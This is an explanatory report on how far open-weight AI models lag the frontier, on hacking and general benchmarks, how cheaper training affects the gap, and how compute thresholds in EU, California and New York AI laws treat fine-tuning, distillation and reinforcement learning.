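The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

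Other measurements give similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched the Artificial Analysis index score of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, one on hacking and one on reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
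| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September 2026 | Not named | About 7 months |

The shortest lags in the table are probably too short. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is smallest. The lag then grows until the next open release. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

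The measurements also show only how old the closed models are that open ones can match now, while the formula predicts when followers will match today's frontier. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. When the two institutes later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models, The Decoder reports.

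The lag shows no clear trend, either. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months, for open models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months. On Epoch AI's index, the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months.

### Why followers are closer than the formula predicts

With B = 10, g × h must be about 52 for a lag of seven months, 100 for six months and 1,000 for four months. If followers' compute grew fivefold a year (h = 5), g would have to be about 10, 20 and 200 respectively. The first two values are within the range of most central estimates (3 to 20), but the third is ten times the top of that range.

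But followers' training runs don't seem to have grown that fast. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and 5.8×10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), which is growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. With h = 1.7, even a seven-month lag requires a g of about 30.

Kimi K2.5 is a clearer example of the same problem. It scored 148.2 on the index, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25 FLOP, 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. If better methods alone explained this difference in compute, g would have to be about 170.

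At least three of the formula's assumptions could be wrong:

- It assumes that the leader's model took as little compute as possible. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute, which probably says more about Grok 4 than about general progress.
- It counts only the compute in the final run. A follower that distils a leader's model, or learns from its research, may improve faster than an average g implies.
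- It treats a benchmark score as the capability itself, although followers may tune their models to the tests.

The gap in points also suggests that followers make up part of their disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. At that rate, a tenfold difference in compute should produce a gap of 15 points, but the measured gap is 8 points, which is what a difference of about 3.4-fold would produce. That fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

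The lag will lengthen if leaders' compute grows faster than followers'. If g is 20 and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year while the follower's grows 1.7-fold, B rises from 10 to 29 within a year, and the lag rises from 8 months to almost 12. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between US and Chinese companies has stayed about the same so far, which would explain why the capability gap has too. It thinks the compute gap could widen over the next few years, because US companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Chinese companies can partly get around the controls by renting or smuggling chips. Leaders may also pull ahead by using more AI systems in their own research.

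### Cheaper training also helps the leader

It may seem that followers must eventually catch up if the match cost keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this doesn't follow. They distinguish two results of cheaper training:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
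- The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. This applies to every developer, including the one with the largest budget.

Suppose the leader has 10^26 FLOP, the follower has 10^25, and methods become six times as efficient in a year. The follower can then do what would have taken 6×10^25 FLOP a year earlier, which brings it close to the old frontier. The leader can do what would have taken 6×10^26, so the follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute and, by the estimate above, would still be 15 points behind.

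This example assumes that both developers can use the new methods equally well and that their budgets stay the same. Pilz and colleagues argue that both assumptions favour the follower, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret. A leader can also give up its advantage by releasing its weights.

The follower catches up if performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer buys much advantage at that task. A brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts that, in AI generally, "meek" models trained with modest resources will approach the best ones because each additional dollar buys less improvement.

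Whether that happens depends partly on how one measures performance. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with a tenth of the compute has about 1.5 times the reducible loss, a difference of 0.032 in the 10^26 FLOP example. That difference would shrink to 0.014 if both developers had 100 times the effective compute, and it would approach zero as compute kept growing. But the gap on the capabilities index would stay the same, because multiplying compute by a given factor has always added about the same number of points. The evidence so far favours a persistent gap, since open models have been several months behind for years, but there could still be a ceiling that no model has reached yet.

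Even a small lead can matter a lot in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples, because a slightly better model can win most contests. In other fields, a follower's model that matches last year's frontier at a lower price may be good enough for its customers. AISI found that, on hacking tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

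### Which training counts towards a legal threshold?

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. If a developer builds on an existing model, that decision can depend on whether the law counts only the new training or the original training as well.

Suppose a company downloads a model that took 6×10^25 FLOP to train. It wants a model that would take twice as much from scratch (r = 2), and it inherits half of the old training (φ = 0.5). Its new training then takes 1.5 times 6×10^25 FLOP:

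| What the regulator counts | Compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| New training only | 9×10^25 FLOP | No |
| What the new model would have taken from scratch | 1.2×10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| Old and new training together | 1.5×10^26 FLOP | Yes |

The middle row is the best measure of capability, but nobody can observe it directly. As long as φ is no more than 1, the sum of the old and new training compute is at least as high as the middle row, so any model that would have crossed the threshold if trained from scratch also crosses it under a cumulative count. Such a model can fall below the threshold if a new post-training method makes the old weights worth more compute than was used to train them.

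The European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to cumulative compute, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before a model's release (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

The EU's one-third criterion is used to decide whether a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. A company could add up to 3.3×10^25 FLOP to a 10^26 FLOP model without meeting the criterion, even though that is more than three times the systemic-risk threshold. If the company inherited all the old training, this would give an r of 1.33. It might achieve much more with RL. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero took about 4% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, so another company could have done the same work and stayed far below one-third.

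Cursor, by contrast, is far above it, having added 5.7 times the compute of its base model, Kimi K2.5, to make Composer 2.5. Using Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, the added compute is about 3.3×10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the figure implied by the estimate for the older Kimi K2. The total of 3.9×10^25 FLOP is above the EU's 10^25 threshold, although the base model alone was below it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. Under that bill, the company in the example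 could have avoided regulation by starting from a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled models too, if the teacher was a frontier model and the student's training compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Counting the compute used for RL matters more as developers rely on RL more. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from post-training. A regulator that counted only pre-training compute would record the same amount for both models.

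### Ways to stay below a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos examine how a developer could get a more capable model without crossing a threshold. They wrote mainly about the EU's AI Act and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but other compute thresholds can have the same gaps. They discuss four methods:

| Method | Effect on compute | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
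| Fine-tuning an existing model | The developer may not have to count the fine-tuning | Count it in the US once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Distillation and other reuse of a trained model | Saves up to about 10 times | Take the saving into account |
| Growing a small model into a larger one | Saves 20–76% | Take the saving into account |
| Using more compute to answer each question | 100 to 1,000 times as much can replace about 100 times as much training | Include the compute for answering |

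They chose 15% to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, and to catch disguised retraining. They calculate that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, the smallest reliably detectable improvement.

That calculation appears to be wrong because it applies an exponent to the whole loss that holds only for the reducible part. For a model like Chinchilla, 2% of the whole loss is about a quarter of the reducible part, and removing that much takes about five times the compute by the corrected formula. A 15% limit may still be a practical way to separate small changes from large ones, but the scaling law doesn't support it.

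A single multiplier for distillation is also hard to apply, because distillation saves much more compute for narrow skills than for broad abilities. If a regulator multiplied every distilled model's compute by ten, it would overstate the abilities of some models and understate those of others.

Rules about training can't cover someone who downloads a model's weights, because that person doesn't train anything. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it where nobody can monitor them, and that the developer can't take the model back.

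### What a fixed threshold misses as methods improve

A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, it will take less than 10^25 after about 25 months if g is 3, or about nine months if g is 20. By then, a developer could train a model with that capability without crossing the thresholds in California, New York or the EU. A follower with a tenth of the compute and no growth in compute would need the same time to reach that capability.

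Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 score about the same on Epoch AI's index, but Grok 4 took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took less than 10^25.

More models also pass the threshold as leading developers' budgets grow. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. They knew of none above 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4 passed that level in 2025. A fixed threshold therefore covers the largest developers' new models but not the cheaper models that later match them.

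That may be enough if the aim is to find dangerous abilities early. Pilz and colleagues expect such abilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors, and suggest that governments use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. AISI also sees the lag of open models as a chance for defenders to act first, though by its figures the lag is only four to seven months.

To control who has a given capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold as the match cost falls. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 1.1×10^25 if g is 3, or to 2.5×10^23 if g is 20. At the earlier price of $225 million for 10^26 FLOP, the lower of these thresholds would cover runs that cost about $560,000, which many small companies and universities can afford. Regulators don't know g well enough to choose between these figures in advance.

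Lawmakers could instead define the threshold by capability. An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission lower its compute threshold as algorithms improve, and designate models based on their benchmark scores. A capability test covers capable models even if they were cheap to train. But developers often can't predict a model's scores before training it, though they can calculate how much compute it will use.
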